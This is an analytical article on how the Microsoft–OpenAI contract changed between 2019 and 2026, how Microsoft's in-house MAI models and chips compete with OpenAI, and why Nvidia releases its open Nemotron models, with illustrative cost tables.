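The October 2025 version ended Microsoft's right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. GeekWire presents the two changes as an exchange. The right of first refusal let Microsoft decline orders that looked unprofitable or too hard to deliver. The purchase commitment gives Microsoft more certain income, but Microsoft must have the data centres ready and relies on OpenAI being able to pay. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 Microsoft had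 $625 billion of signed cloud orders still to deliver, and that OpenAI accounted for 45% of them, or about $281 billion.

### Where OpenAI sells its models

Microsoft's exclusivity on sales lasted longer than its exclusivity on compute. Under the January 2025 terms, customers could get OpenAI's API from OpenAI or through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and it ran on Azure either way. A company that kept its data and software on Amazon's cloud could not buy OpenAI's models through its Amazon account.

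The October 2025 version made exceptions that let OpenAI develop products jointly with other firms and serve them on any cloud, unless they were API products, which stayed exclusive to Azure. OpenAI could also provide the API to US national security customers on any cloud.

In April 2026 Microsoft gave up the rest of this exclusivity. OpenAI (2026) announced that it could serve all its products to customers on any cloud. Azure still gets new products first, except where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" the features they need. Taken literally, this wording lets OpenAI skip Azure only if Microsoft both is unable to support the features and chooses not to. Several news reports, including Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*, replace the "and" with "or", which would give OpenAI more freedom. Azure's head start would be worth little to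 Microsoft if it lasted only a few hours, but several months would restore much of the old advantage. The announcement does not specify its length.

### The licence to OpenAI's technology

In 2019 OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, told Fortune that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

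By 2023 Microsoft's rights were much broader. Molo said at the trial that the new agreement gave Microsoft exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology and allowed it to place 20 engineers inside OpenAI during the first three years. Nadella accepted that one in ten engineers at OpenAI would then be a Microsoft employee. Microsoft (2023) announced that the agreement also let each company sell the resulting technology independently. Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT could therefore compete for the same users with the same underlying models.

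The October 2025 announcement describes the licence in the most detail. It separates research IP, the confidential methods for developing models and systems, from other IP.

- Research IP includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. Microsoft's rights to it were to end when a panel of experts verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.
- Microsoft's other rights run through 2032. They cover the weights and the architecture (the design of the model), the code for running it and for fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular use), and data-centre hardware and software.
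- The later date also applies to models developed after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement does not define.
- OpenAI's consumer hardware is outside the licence.

If OpenAI released a new model in 2031, Microsoft could run it and adapt it for customers but would have no right to learn how OpenAI made it. Microsoft would need its own methods by then to build a successor without OpenAI.

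According to the same announcement, Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI alone or with others, which implies an earlier restriction. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology for this before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. These were probably caps on the size of training runs, since they were described as significantly larger than the systems then used for leading models. Caps that high would not have affected Microsoft immediately. OpenAI gained the right to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria.

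Since April 2026 the licence has been non-exclusive, so OpenAI can grant similar rights to other companies. The new announcement mentions models and products but not research IP, so it is unclear whether the October terms on research still apply.

### Revenue share

Microsoft's January 2025 announcement described revenue sharing in both directions. OpenAI paid Microsoft a 20% revenue share, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), and Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's models. Each company therefore earned something even when a customer chose the other.

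In April 2026, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI models sold through Azure. When a customer buys from OpenAI directly, OpenAI owes Microsoft at most $20 of every $100. OpenAI may have other income from Azure sales that neither company has announced, but it now has a stronger reason to win customers itself or through other clouds. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* notes that the companies have not disclosed how much they have paid each other.

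OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap. The companies did not publish the amount of the cap when they announced it. Ground News gives it as $38 billion in a summary of trial coverage, which is weak evidence for such an important number. At 20%, OpenAI would reach $38 billion after $190 billion of sales. If the cap counts only payments after April 2026, it saves OpenAI money only if covered sales average more than about $41 billion a year from then through 2030.

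Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that period, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. The revenue figure combines revenue share with other sales, so it does not show how much came from each.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI's founders set out to build AGI to benefit humanity and did not want an investor to own the result. The 2019 contract, as quoted by techyes, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which closely follows OpenAI's charter. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI arrived, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

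The definition came without a test, so a court would have had to decide which work counts as economically valuable, how much of it is "most", and whether a system that does the work but costs more than people outperforms them. The 2023 agreement apparently added a financial condition. The news site The Information, quoted by Willison, reported in December 2024 that AGI would require systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Microsoft's own maximum was $92 billion, so the condition would have protected most of its return before OpenAI could end the licence.

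Accounts of the 2023 terms conflict. Molo told the court that the terms extended Microsoft's access to include AGI, and The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would have access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. Yet the October 2025 announcement presents rights to models after AGI as new. The $100 billion profit condition may explain part of the conflict. A system could match people at most work and still be far from producing that much profit, and Microsoft would then have kept its rights to something that many people would call AGI.

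Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025). The threat of a declaration could help OpenAI in negotiations even if it never made one. The Reuters commentary *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argued that the vague terms and the money at stake made a legal dispute almost inevitable.

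The October version required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. It also reduced the effect of a declaration. Microsoft would lose its research rights, the exclusive API and further revenue share, but it would keep the models until 2032. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, dismissing the idea of claiming to have reached it as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

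In February 2026 the companies stated that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's revenue-share payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. The quoted phrase applies only to those payments, but the licence to models and products now has a fixed end date, and the exclusivity that AGI would have ended no longer exists. The panel might still matter for research IP if the October terms on it survive.

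### Why the companies kept renegotiating

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing. In announcing its partnership with Microsoft, it said the most obvious way to raise the money was to build a product, but that this would mean "changing our focus". Licensing technology to Microsoft instead allowed OpenAI to concentrate on research. Microsoft said it wanted to make Azure a platform for advanced AI and give more people access to the technology.

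An internal email from April 2022 shows a more defensive motive for the larger investment that followed. Nadella feared that Microsoft would become "the next IBM" and OpenAI the next Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* In the 1980s IBM bought the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft, which then earned much of the profit from the PC business. Musk's lawyers chose the email to show that Microsoft's motives were commercial, but Nadella wrote it long before the lawsuit. The email also helps explain the broad rights of 2023, since a company that fears dependence on a supplier will want to be able to use the technology without that supplier.

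By January 2025 OpenAI wanted more computing power than one provider could readily supply. Altman had complained about Microsoft's ability to meet OpenAI's needs, according to Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious*. The new terms came with the announcement of Stargate, a project to build OpenAI data centres in which Microsoft was also a partner.

The October 2025 changes came about instead because OpenAI wanted to convert its business into a company with ordinary shares, and Microsoft agreed to this as part of the settlement. In return, Microsoft got the longer licence, the $250 billion order and permission to pursue AGI by itself, which it wanted because it was planning its own frontier models. OpenAI became free to buy compute elsewhere and to develop products with other firms. In their joint announcement, the companies described the changes as helping each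 of them to "independently continue advancing innovation and growth".

Those terms lasted six months. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI, and its cloud became the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents. Microsoft still had exclusive rights to API products that OpenAI developed with third parties. Microsoft and OpenAI announced at the time that their partnership was unchanged, but Microsoft reportedly considered legal action in March. The disagreement may have been about whether software that OpenAI built with Amazon counted as an API product, a category that the October announcement didn't define. Foley notes that Microsoft didn't sue.

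OpenAI's wish to sell more widely is clearest in a memo by Denise Dresser, its revenue chief, which leaked in April, shortly before the new agreement. Dresser wrote that the partnership with Microsoft had been "foundational to our success" but had "also limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". She called demand since the Amazon deal "frankly staggering", though the reports give no sales figures to support this and she had an interest in promoting the new sales channel. The underlying problem was still real, because large companies often prefer to buy software through the cloud they already use, and Anthropic was selling on several. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at Futurum Group, told CIO Dive (2026) that OpenAI could not risk staying on one cloud while rivals such as Anthropic expanded across many.

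The public explanation for the April agreement was milder than Dresser's. In identical announcements, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that they wanted to simplify the partnership and offer "flexibility, certainty and a focus on delivering the benefits of AI broadly".

### Who gained from the April 2026 version

Investors at first saw the new contract as a loss for Microsoft, whose shares fell about 3% on the day, while those of Amazon and Google's parent company rose slightly, according to The Next Web. Azure had been the only large public cloud to offer OpenAI's most capable models, which gave customers who wanted them a reason to choose it. But one day's price movement is weak evidence of a loss, and much of the change had already happened. OpenAI had agreements with Amazon and Google before April, and Foley describes the new contract as Microsoft's official blessing for them.

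How much Microsoft gave up on the revenue share depends on OpenAI's growth and on when a panel would have verified AGI. The table shows what OpenAI would owe on sales between May 2026 and the end of 2030. It uses invented sales figures, the 20% rate and the reported $38 billion cap, and it assumes that earlier payments don't count towards the cap.

| Average yearly sales | AGI verified | Owed under October 2025 terms | Owed under April 2026 terms |
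|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | End of 2028 | $16 billion | $28 billion |
| $30 billion | Not before 2031 | $28 billion, and more after 2030 | $28 billion |
| $80 billion | End of 2028 | $43 billion | $38 billion |
| $80 billion | Not before 2031 | $75 billion, and more after 2030 | $38 billion |

Microsoft does better under the April terms if OpenAI grows slowly and a panel verifies AGI early, although that combination seems unlikely. If OpenAI grows quickly, the cap can save OpenAI tens of billions of dollars. Microsoft recovers part of this through its 27% stake in OpenAI, so it loses roughly 73 cents, before tax, for every dollar of revenue share it gives up. Microsoft also saves whatever it would have paid OpenAI on Azure sales.

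The licence is probably Microsoft's most valuable remaining right. It lets Microsoft sell OpenAI's models and use them in its own products until 2032, even if relations between the companies break down. Microsoft can also offer Anthropic's models and develop its own. David Berry, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that Microsoft could choose the best models to offer, while OpenAI had to be the best to attract cloud providers.

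Some commentators overstate what the April agreement changed. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes a rewritten deal that freed Microsoft to compete directly with OpenAI, but Microsoft had already received permission to pursue AGI in October 2025. The Next Web argues that giving up exclusivity makes sense only if Microsoft no longer needed it, but Microsoft had other reasons to agree. It was in a dispute with one of its largest customers, and the settlement ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI and ensured that an early declaration of AGI would not stop OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

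OpenAI probably gained more from this version. The new terms removed the main legal obstacle to selling through Amazon and Google, and limited a payment that would otherwise have grown with OpenAI's success. They also weakened Microsoft's ability to threaten OpenAI, because fewer of OpenAI's sales now depend on a single supplier and Microsoft would gain less by refusing to serve it. The $250 billion commitment strengthens Microsoft's position, however, because OpenAI owes it that money wherever OpenAI finds its customers.

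Microsoft's income from OpenAI has continued to rise, reaching $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). The two companies do not appear to have announced another amendment by then.

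## Microsoft and OpenAI as rivals in models and sales

Microsoft was replacing OpenAI's models in some of its own products while its income from OpenAI was rising. Its contract with OpenAI has let it pursue AGI independently since October 2025, and its AI unit, Microsoft AI, develops models under the name MAI. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, runs the unit. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to companies that also buy Microsoft's office software.

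### How a request moves to an in-house model

When someone asks Copilot to draft an email or correct a formula, Microsoft decides which model handles the request. Its engineers can choose one model for a whole feature, or use a router, a program that sends easy requests to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large model. The user pays the same subscription price either way and may not notice when the model changes.

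In *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, Suleyman (2026) explains that Microsoft designed the small model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash to handle up to 90% of the tasks in its security system MDASH and leave the hardest 10% to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. He reports that the combination came first on CyberGym, a security test, 12 percentage points ahead of Anthropic's Mythos at half the cost.

Microsoft also sells Decision-1.1, a model that can route requests. It attaches a confidence score to each choice, so an application can pass a request on when the score is low (Dotson, 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*). Microsoft built the model on Gemma 4, which comes from its competitor Google.

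Microsoft's savings from switching models depend on how it obtained the old model. In the table, which uses invented figures, 1,000 Copilot requests bring in $30 of subscription income.

| Model that answers | Microsoft's computing cost | Payment to a partner | Left for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's model, bought through an API | $0 | $20 | $10 |
| Partner's model, run by Microsoft under a licence | $10 | $0 | $20 |
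| Small in-house model | $2 | $0 | $28 |

Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, writes that by using its own model Microsoft keeps a margin it would otherwise pay a partner. That matches the first row of the table, but OpenAI's case may be closer to the second, because Microsoft has a licence to run OpenAI's models until 2032 and in April 2026 stopped paying OpenAI a share of its Azure sales of them. The companies have not announced what Microsoft pays, if anything, when Copilot uses those models. If it pays little, replacing an OpenAI model mainly saves chip time, and most of the savings Suleyman reports are indeed in chip costs.

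A router saves money only if the small model succeeds often enough. If the small model tries every request first and the router passes its failures to the large, licensed model, 1,000 requests cost $2 plus $10 times the share that fails. With 10% failures, the total is $3. With more than 80% failures, Microsoft would spend less by using the large model from the start. This calculation leaves out failures that the router does not detect, which leave the user with a worse answer.

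### The models of June and July 2026

Microsoft announced seven MAI models at its Build conference in June. Five were updates of existing models, according to The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat*. The most important new one was MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers.

Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from other companies' models, meaning it did not train on their outputs. In blind comparisons, people preferred its answers to those of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, according to Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine*. *Microsoft strikes out on its own* reports that the model came third on a 2025 mathematics contest in Microsoft's own tests. Microsoft at first offered the model only as a private preview and did not disclose a price, so outsiders could not easily check these results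 or compare its value.

The Stack reads the launch as a declaration that Microsoft would not replace its dependence on OpenAI with dependence on Anthropic. Suleyman argues that any model a business relies on could disappear after a security incident, a disagreement or a geopolitical change, so he wants every model in a product to be replaceable.

On 7 July, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had begun moving some features to MAI models. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) explains that Microsoft chose tasks where its own models had an advantage in cost or data residency (the country where a customer's data stays). OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still handled most Copilot traffic. Three weeks later, Suleyman published a list of products that used MAI models.

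| Product | MAI model | Result reported by Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code, for programmers | MAI-Code-1-Flash | 10% higher rate of accepted code than GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Excel | The same model with further training in Excel | Comparable to GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks |
| PowerPoint | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | Chip costs up to 84% lower than with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 |
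| OneDrive image editing | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | 26% increase in the rate at which users save the result |
| Dynamics 365 Contact Center | MAI-Voice-2-Flash | Chip costs up to 89% lower |
| Dragon Copilot, for medical staff | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Half the errors in transcribing speech and identifying languages |

These tasks are narrow and people repeat them often, so a small specialised model is worth training. Some of the evidence is better than an ordinary test score because it measures whether users kept the code or the picture. But Microsoft chose which results to publish, and the "up to" figures are best cases. GPT-5.4 Mini and Haiku are the small models in their families, so beating them is weak evidence of ability in harder programming work.

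The Excel model can run on Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips. That leaves more of the newest chips for other work, including the computing Microsoft sells to OpenAI. Replacing OpenAI's model in Excel could therefore help Microsoft supply OpenAI.

### The November models

Microsoft released seven more models at its Ignite conference on 17 November. The table shows the comparisons with OpenAI and Anthropic from Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

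| Microsoft's model | Compared with | Quality | Relative price |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Higher on the security test CyberGymE2E | Less than 2% of the cost per task |
| MAI Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | About 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | Equal | 65% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Equal | 20% |

Microsoft's comparison of MAI Code 2 with Opus 5.5 is the most striking, partly because Opus is so expensive. If Microsoft used the same test and the same kind of price to compare MAI Code 2 with Opus and with GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus costs about eight times as much as Sol and is only about 2% better. A customer who cares about price would probably already be using Sol, and would save 60% by switching to MAI Code 2, compared with 95% for a customer switching from Opus.

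The result also depends on the test. Aleinikov (2026) refers to a "cliff" in the model's performance on SWE-Atlas, another programming test, in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*. A small average difference can matter a great deal in a long programming task, because one early mistake may spoil hours of later work.

Both new coding models are available on GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and developing software. GitHub's assistant, Copilot, competes with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A cheap in-house coding model lets Microsoft lower its prices or keep more of the revenue from each subscription without waiting for a partner to lower prices.

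### MAI-Base-2

Most of the MAI models in Microsoft's products are small. Microsoft AI (2026) announced a much larger one, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October in *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*. Its 2.8 trillion parameters let it store a lot of information, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 80 billion of them, or about 3%, for each piece of text it processes.

Ehsan reports that Microsoft spent 38 days in August and September on MAI-Base-2's pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, using about 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The previous base model used 8,192 chips of the same type, according to *MAI-1*. The new run took about 14.6 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $58 million at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. Salaries, data, failed experiments and later training would add to that, but Microsoft spent $115.95 billion on capital projects in the year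 to June 2026, so it can easily afford such runs if it has the chips to spare.

A product based on MAI-Base-2 probably won't be Microsoft's cheapest, because the model uses 80 billion parameters for each token, compared with 5 billion for MAI-Code-1-Flash and 35 billion for MAI-Thinking-1. Its most likely use is for difficult requests of the kind that MDASH sends to GPT-5.4.

Suleyman told staff on the day of the announcement that MAI-Base-2 was stronger than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter as much computing to train. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting, reports that Microsoft made the comparison privately, using technical information it had about OpenAI's models, including one code-named Spud. The test measured how well each model recognised and predicted patterns in information.

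Suleyman's claim about computing is hard to check because outsiders lack the information about OpenAI's models that Microsoft used. Microsoft also published a comparison with an open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, and described MAI-Base-2 as 4 to 12 times more efficient in its use of calculations during pre-training. Suleyman cited the top of that range when he spoke to staff.

Microsoft and OpenAI both published perplexity numbers in November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, partly to support shared safety standards. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its log-perplexity is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower number means better predictions.

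Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* that Suleyman replied that Microsoft's model had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Faisal calls Microsoft's model MAI-2 Base, apparently another name for MAI-Base-2. On the same scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these scores mean GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and Microsoft's model about 44%.

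"In the same ballpark" is a weaker claim than Suleyman made in October. The two tests may have used different text, so both claims could be true. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that scores also vary with how a developer divides text into tokens and with its data and training methods. OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of text for the test that it had kept out of training.

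Perplexity also measures only pre-training. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a usable product. Two companies with equally good base models could therefore end up with products of very different quality.

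In October MAI-Base-2 was still in post-training. A finished product would have to complete long tasks, follow instructions, use software tools and avoid harmful mistakes, at a price and speed customers accept. OpenAI has also improved its base model, which predicts text much better in GPT-6.2 than in GPT-5.2.

Microsoft plans to license the weights to trusted partners through Foundry, but in October it gave no release date or price. In mid-November the reasoning model on its website was still MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft's target is to trail the leading models by three to six months. GPT-5.6 was already in use in July, so Microsoft would have to release a product that matches it by the end of January 2027 at the latest to meet that target.

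### The Maia 200 chip

Microsoft's Maia 200 chip could further lower the cost of running these models. Microsoft tested MAI-Thinking-1 on Maia 200 and Nvidia's GB200, and reported that its models had 1.4 times the performance per watt on Maia 200 (Microsoft AI, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026). At that ratio, the same work needs about 29% less electricity, and a data centre with a fixed power supply can answer 40% more requests.

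Performance per watt does not include the price of the chip or the cost of adapting software to it. Microsoft tuned its own model for Maia and would need a similar effort to get the same benefit with a partner's model, which gives it another reason to prefer its own. However, Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Base-2 on Nvidia's chips, so it would still depend on Nvidia for training even if it switched fully from OpenAI's models to MAI.

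Microsoft warns investors in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to June, that developing its own hardware and AI models could raise costs and reduce margins. The chip and the models are meant to lower costs and raise margins, but Microsoft pays for them in advance and saves money only if it uses them enough.

### OpenAI's products for the workplace

OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of its chatbot for large companies, in August 2023. ChatGPT Enterprise competes with Microsoft 365 Copilot for the same budgets. OpenAI's Codex competes with Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, and its Frontier platform competes with parts of Microsoft's Foundry.

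ChatGPT Work moves further into Microsoft's market with an agent that analyses business data, which many companies do in Excel. At least one customer found the agent not accurate enough, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, which summarises reporting by The Information. OpenAI is building a data platform called Athena to improve its agents' accuracy. Athena stores shared definitions so that agents guess less about a company's figures. Without them, one agent might count a sale when the buyer signs the contract and another when the buyer pays.

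Microsoft is working on the same problem with Foundry IQ, which, according to Dotson, connects a company's documents and application data so that agents can use them. Microsoft has an advantage because many customers already keep their email, files and spreadsheets in its products. OpenAI has to persuade those customers to connect their data to ChatGPT and pay for a second subscription. One dissatisfied customer is weak evidence about ChatGPT Work as a whole, but the Athena project suggests that OpenAI considers the problem serious.

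Microsoft keeps its customer when it replaces GPT with MAI for Copilot in PowerPoint, since only the supplier changes, but if a company chooses ChatGPT Work over Copilot, Microsoft loses the subscription and some of its contact with the people who use its software. Nadella's fear of becoming "the next IBM" was about this kind of loss.

### What Microsoft tells its shareholders

In its annual report for the year to June 2024, Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in AI products and in search and news advertising. By 2026, it had stopped naming competitors in its descriptions of these markets. It left out Google and Amazon as well as OpenAI, so OpenAI's omission is not evidence that the rivalry has eased.

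In its 2026 report, Microsoft describes the rivalry in general terms. It says its AI products compete with those of "frontier model providers, some of which are also current or potential partners", and that some partners are significant Azure customers. Both descriptions fit OpenAI, which Microsoft names elsewhere in the report as a long-term strategic partner. Microsoft now also lists "AI-first application companies" among the competitors to Office, which could include OpenAI because of its workplace products.

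Lawyers write such passages to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, so the passages are poor evidence of Microsoft's intentions. They do show that Microsoft considers the overlap important enough to disclose. Microsoft also says in the report that it believes its research and product development do not materially depend on any single licence. If that is right, Microsoft could continue without its rights to OpenAI's technology, though the passage does not cover how much sales or quality would suffer.

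### Income from OpenAI and the gain from displacing it

The $24.1 billion that Microsoft recorded from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 comes from computing that OpenAI buys and from a share of OpenAI's sales. Neither depends on which model Copilot uses, so Microsoft can replace GPT in its own products and lose almost none of this income. In July, Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, called greater variety in models "a margin improvement opportunity", as Ehsan reports.

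The choice is harder when a customer would otherwise buy from OpenAI. Suppose a company will spend $100 on either ChatGPT or Copilot. If it chooses ChatGPT, Microsoft gets a $20 revenue share and $12 of profit on the extra computing OpenAI buys from Azure. If it chooses Copilot running on an MAI model, Microsoft keeps $60 after costs. The $12 and $60 are invented for illustration.

| | While OpenAI pays a revenue share | After its payments reach the cap |
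|---|---|---|
| Customer chooses ChatGPT | $32 | $12 |
| Customer chooses Copilot | $60 | $60 |
| Microsoft's gain from winning the customer | $28 | $48 |

With these figures, Microsoft always prefers to win the customer, but it does reasonably well when it loses. The cap that OpenAI negotiated in April 2026 has the side effect of giving Microsoft more to gain from taking OpenAI's customers once the payments stop. The compute commitment may add to that gain by letting Microsoft keep the $12 as well. Microsoft's stake, probably still about a quarter of OpenAI, reduces the gain by the same share of any profit OpenAI would have made on the sale.

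This arithmetic applies to one customer at a time. If Microsoft took so many customers that OpenAI could not pay its bills, the commitment would no longer protect Microsoft. At the end of June 2026, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, about three months of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at the year's average rate. Microsoft also builds data centres years in advance to fill OpenAI's orders. If OpenAI could not pay for that capacity, Microsoft would have to find other customers for it or use it itself.

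Microsoft therefore has more incentive to compete hard for individual customers and requests than to try to ruin OpenAI. Refusing to supply computing would put the largest part of the relationship at risk, and refusal also looks unattractive under the foreclosure condition as long as OpenAI can buy elsewhere. The published figures do not show Microsoft's profit on its income from OpenAI, so outsiders cannot calculate exactly how many of OpenAI's customers Microsoft could take before it began to lose money.

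## Why Nvidia gives away models while selling chips to model makers

Nvidia also competes with its customers, but it gives its Nemotron models away. OpenAI and Anthropic, which do much of their computing on Nvidia's chips, sell access to similar models.

### What Nvidia releases

Nvidia published its first Nemotron models, called Nemotron-3, in November 2023. They had 8 billion parameters, and a Nemotron-4 model with 340 billion followed in June 2024. Nvidia has since reused both numbers for newer families. In 2025 it also released Llama Nemotron, a set of models adapted from Meta's open-weight Llama models.

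Nvidia (2025) announced the newer Nemotron 3 family in December 2025, in three sizes: Nano, Super and Ultra. Nano has 30 billion parameters and uses up to 3 billion at a time. Ultra, which came out in 2026, has 550 billion and uses 55 billion, according to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*. The family's design should reduce the computation needed for long tasks. In an ordinary language model, attention layers compare each token with all the earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text grows. Nemotron 3 replaces many of these layers with Mamba layers, which carry forward a compact summary of the text, and keeps a few attention layers to recall details.

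Nvidia publishes much more than the weights:

- With the weights, a company can run and fine-tune the model itself.
- The training data let the company check what the model learned from, or train a different model. In December 2025 Nvidia released datasets with three trillion tokens.
- The recipes describe each stage of training. For Ultra, Nvidia first trained the model on 20 trillion tokens of text. It later trained more than ten specialist models, which graded Ultra's answers in their own subjects after every token.
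- The reinforcement learning environments are practice tasks with automatic scoring, which developers can use to improve a model of their own.

Nvidia wrote its own licences for the earlier models, but Ultra uses OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence for AI models. Companies can modify Ultra and sell products based on it without paying Nvidia. Nvidia could stop releasing new versions, but it could not easily take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Publishing a model is therefore a firmer commitment than the kind of promise Intel's partners had reason to doubt.

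On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced Nemotron 4. The Super version is due in early 2027, and Ultra and a cheaper version called Lightning will follow, according to *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Nvidia is developing the family with a coalition of companies that includes Mistral, a French AI developer with its own models. Nvidia expects Nemotron 4 Super to produce tokens up to five times faster while remaining as accurate as frontier models, but customers cannot yet test that. Employees told The Information that the largest version will probably have at least a trillion parameters, according to Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026).

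### How Nemotron compares with other models

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines ten tests of economically useful tasks into one index. The table shows scores from around the time of Ultra's release.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | 53.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia (US) | 48.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google (US) | 39.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 33.3 |

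Ultra was the best open-weight model from a US developer, but its American competition was weak. It beat Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, which are a fraction of its size, at 31 billion and about 120 billion parameters. Two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, also ranked above it.

Nemotron's advantage is speed. Ultra produced about 183 tokens per second, around three times as many as comparable open models. An agent writing 10,000 tokens would need about 55 seconds with Ultra and nearly three minutes with one of the others. But speed is less useful if the agent fails, and in Nvidia's own tests Ultra completed 54% of the programming tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 67% for Kimi K2.6.

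Nvidia's models compare less well with closed models. In March 2026, Nemotron 3 Super was roughly level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. Haiku is Anthropic's small model, and that version has since been replaced. Ultra scored 81.4% on IFBench, a test of following instructions, close to the 83.3% scored by the best closed model, xAI's Grok 4.3. But IFBench tests only one narrow skill, and Ultra's overall results put it below the top tier.

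Nemotron therefore competes most directly with the small models that labs sell for routine work. The median price for Ultra was $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.60 per million output tokens. Customers can buy access from Nvidia or from many hosting companies, which don't have to recover the cost of developing the model.

### The $26 billion

In March 2026 The Decoder reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion on open models over five years, based on a financial filing and on interviews in WIRED. In its filing for the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia reported the same sum as its commitments under multi-year cloud service agreements, not as money reserved for models. It expected to use the cloud capacity for "research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". DGX Cloud is Nvidia's own cloud service.

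Nvidia later changed the description. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, it linked $29 billion of cloud agreements to its open models and its software for self-driving vehicles (Nvidia, 2026). It named the models Nemotron, Cosmos, which simulates the physical world, and GR00T, which controls robots.

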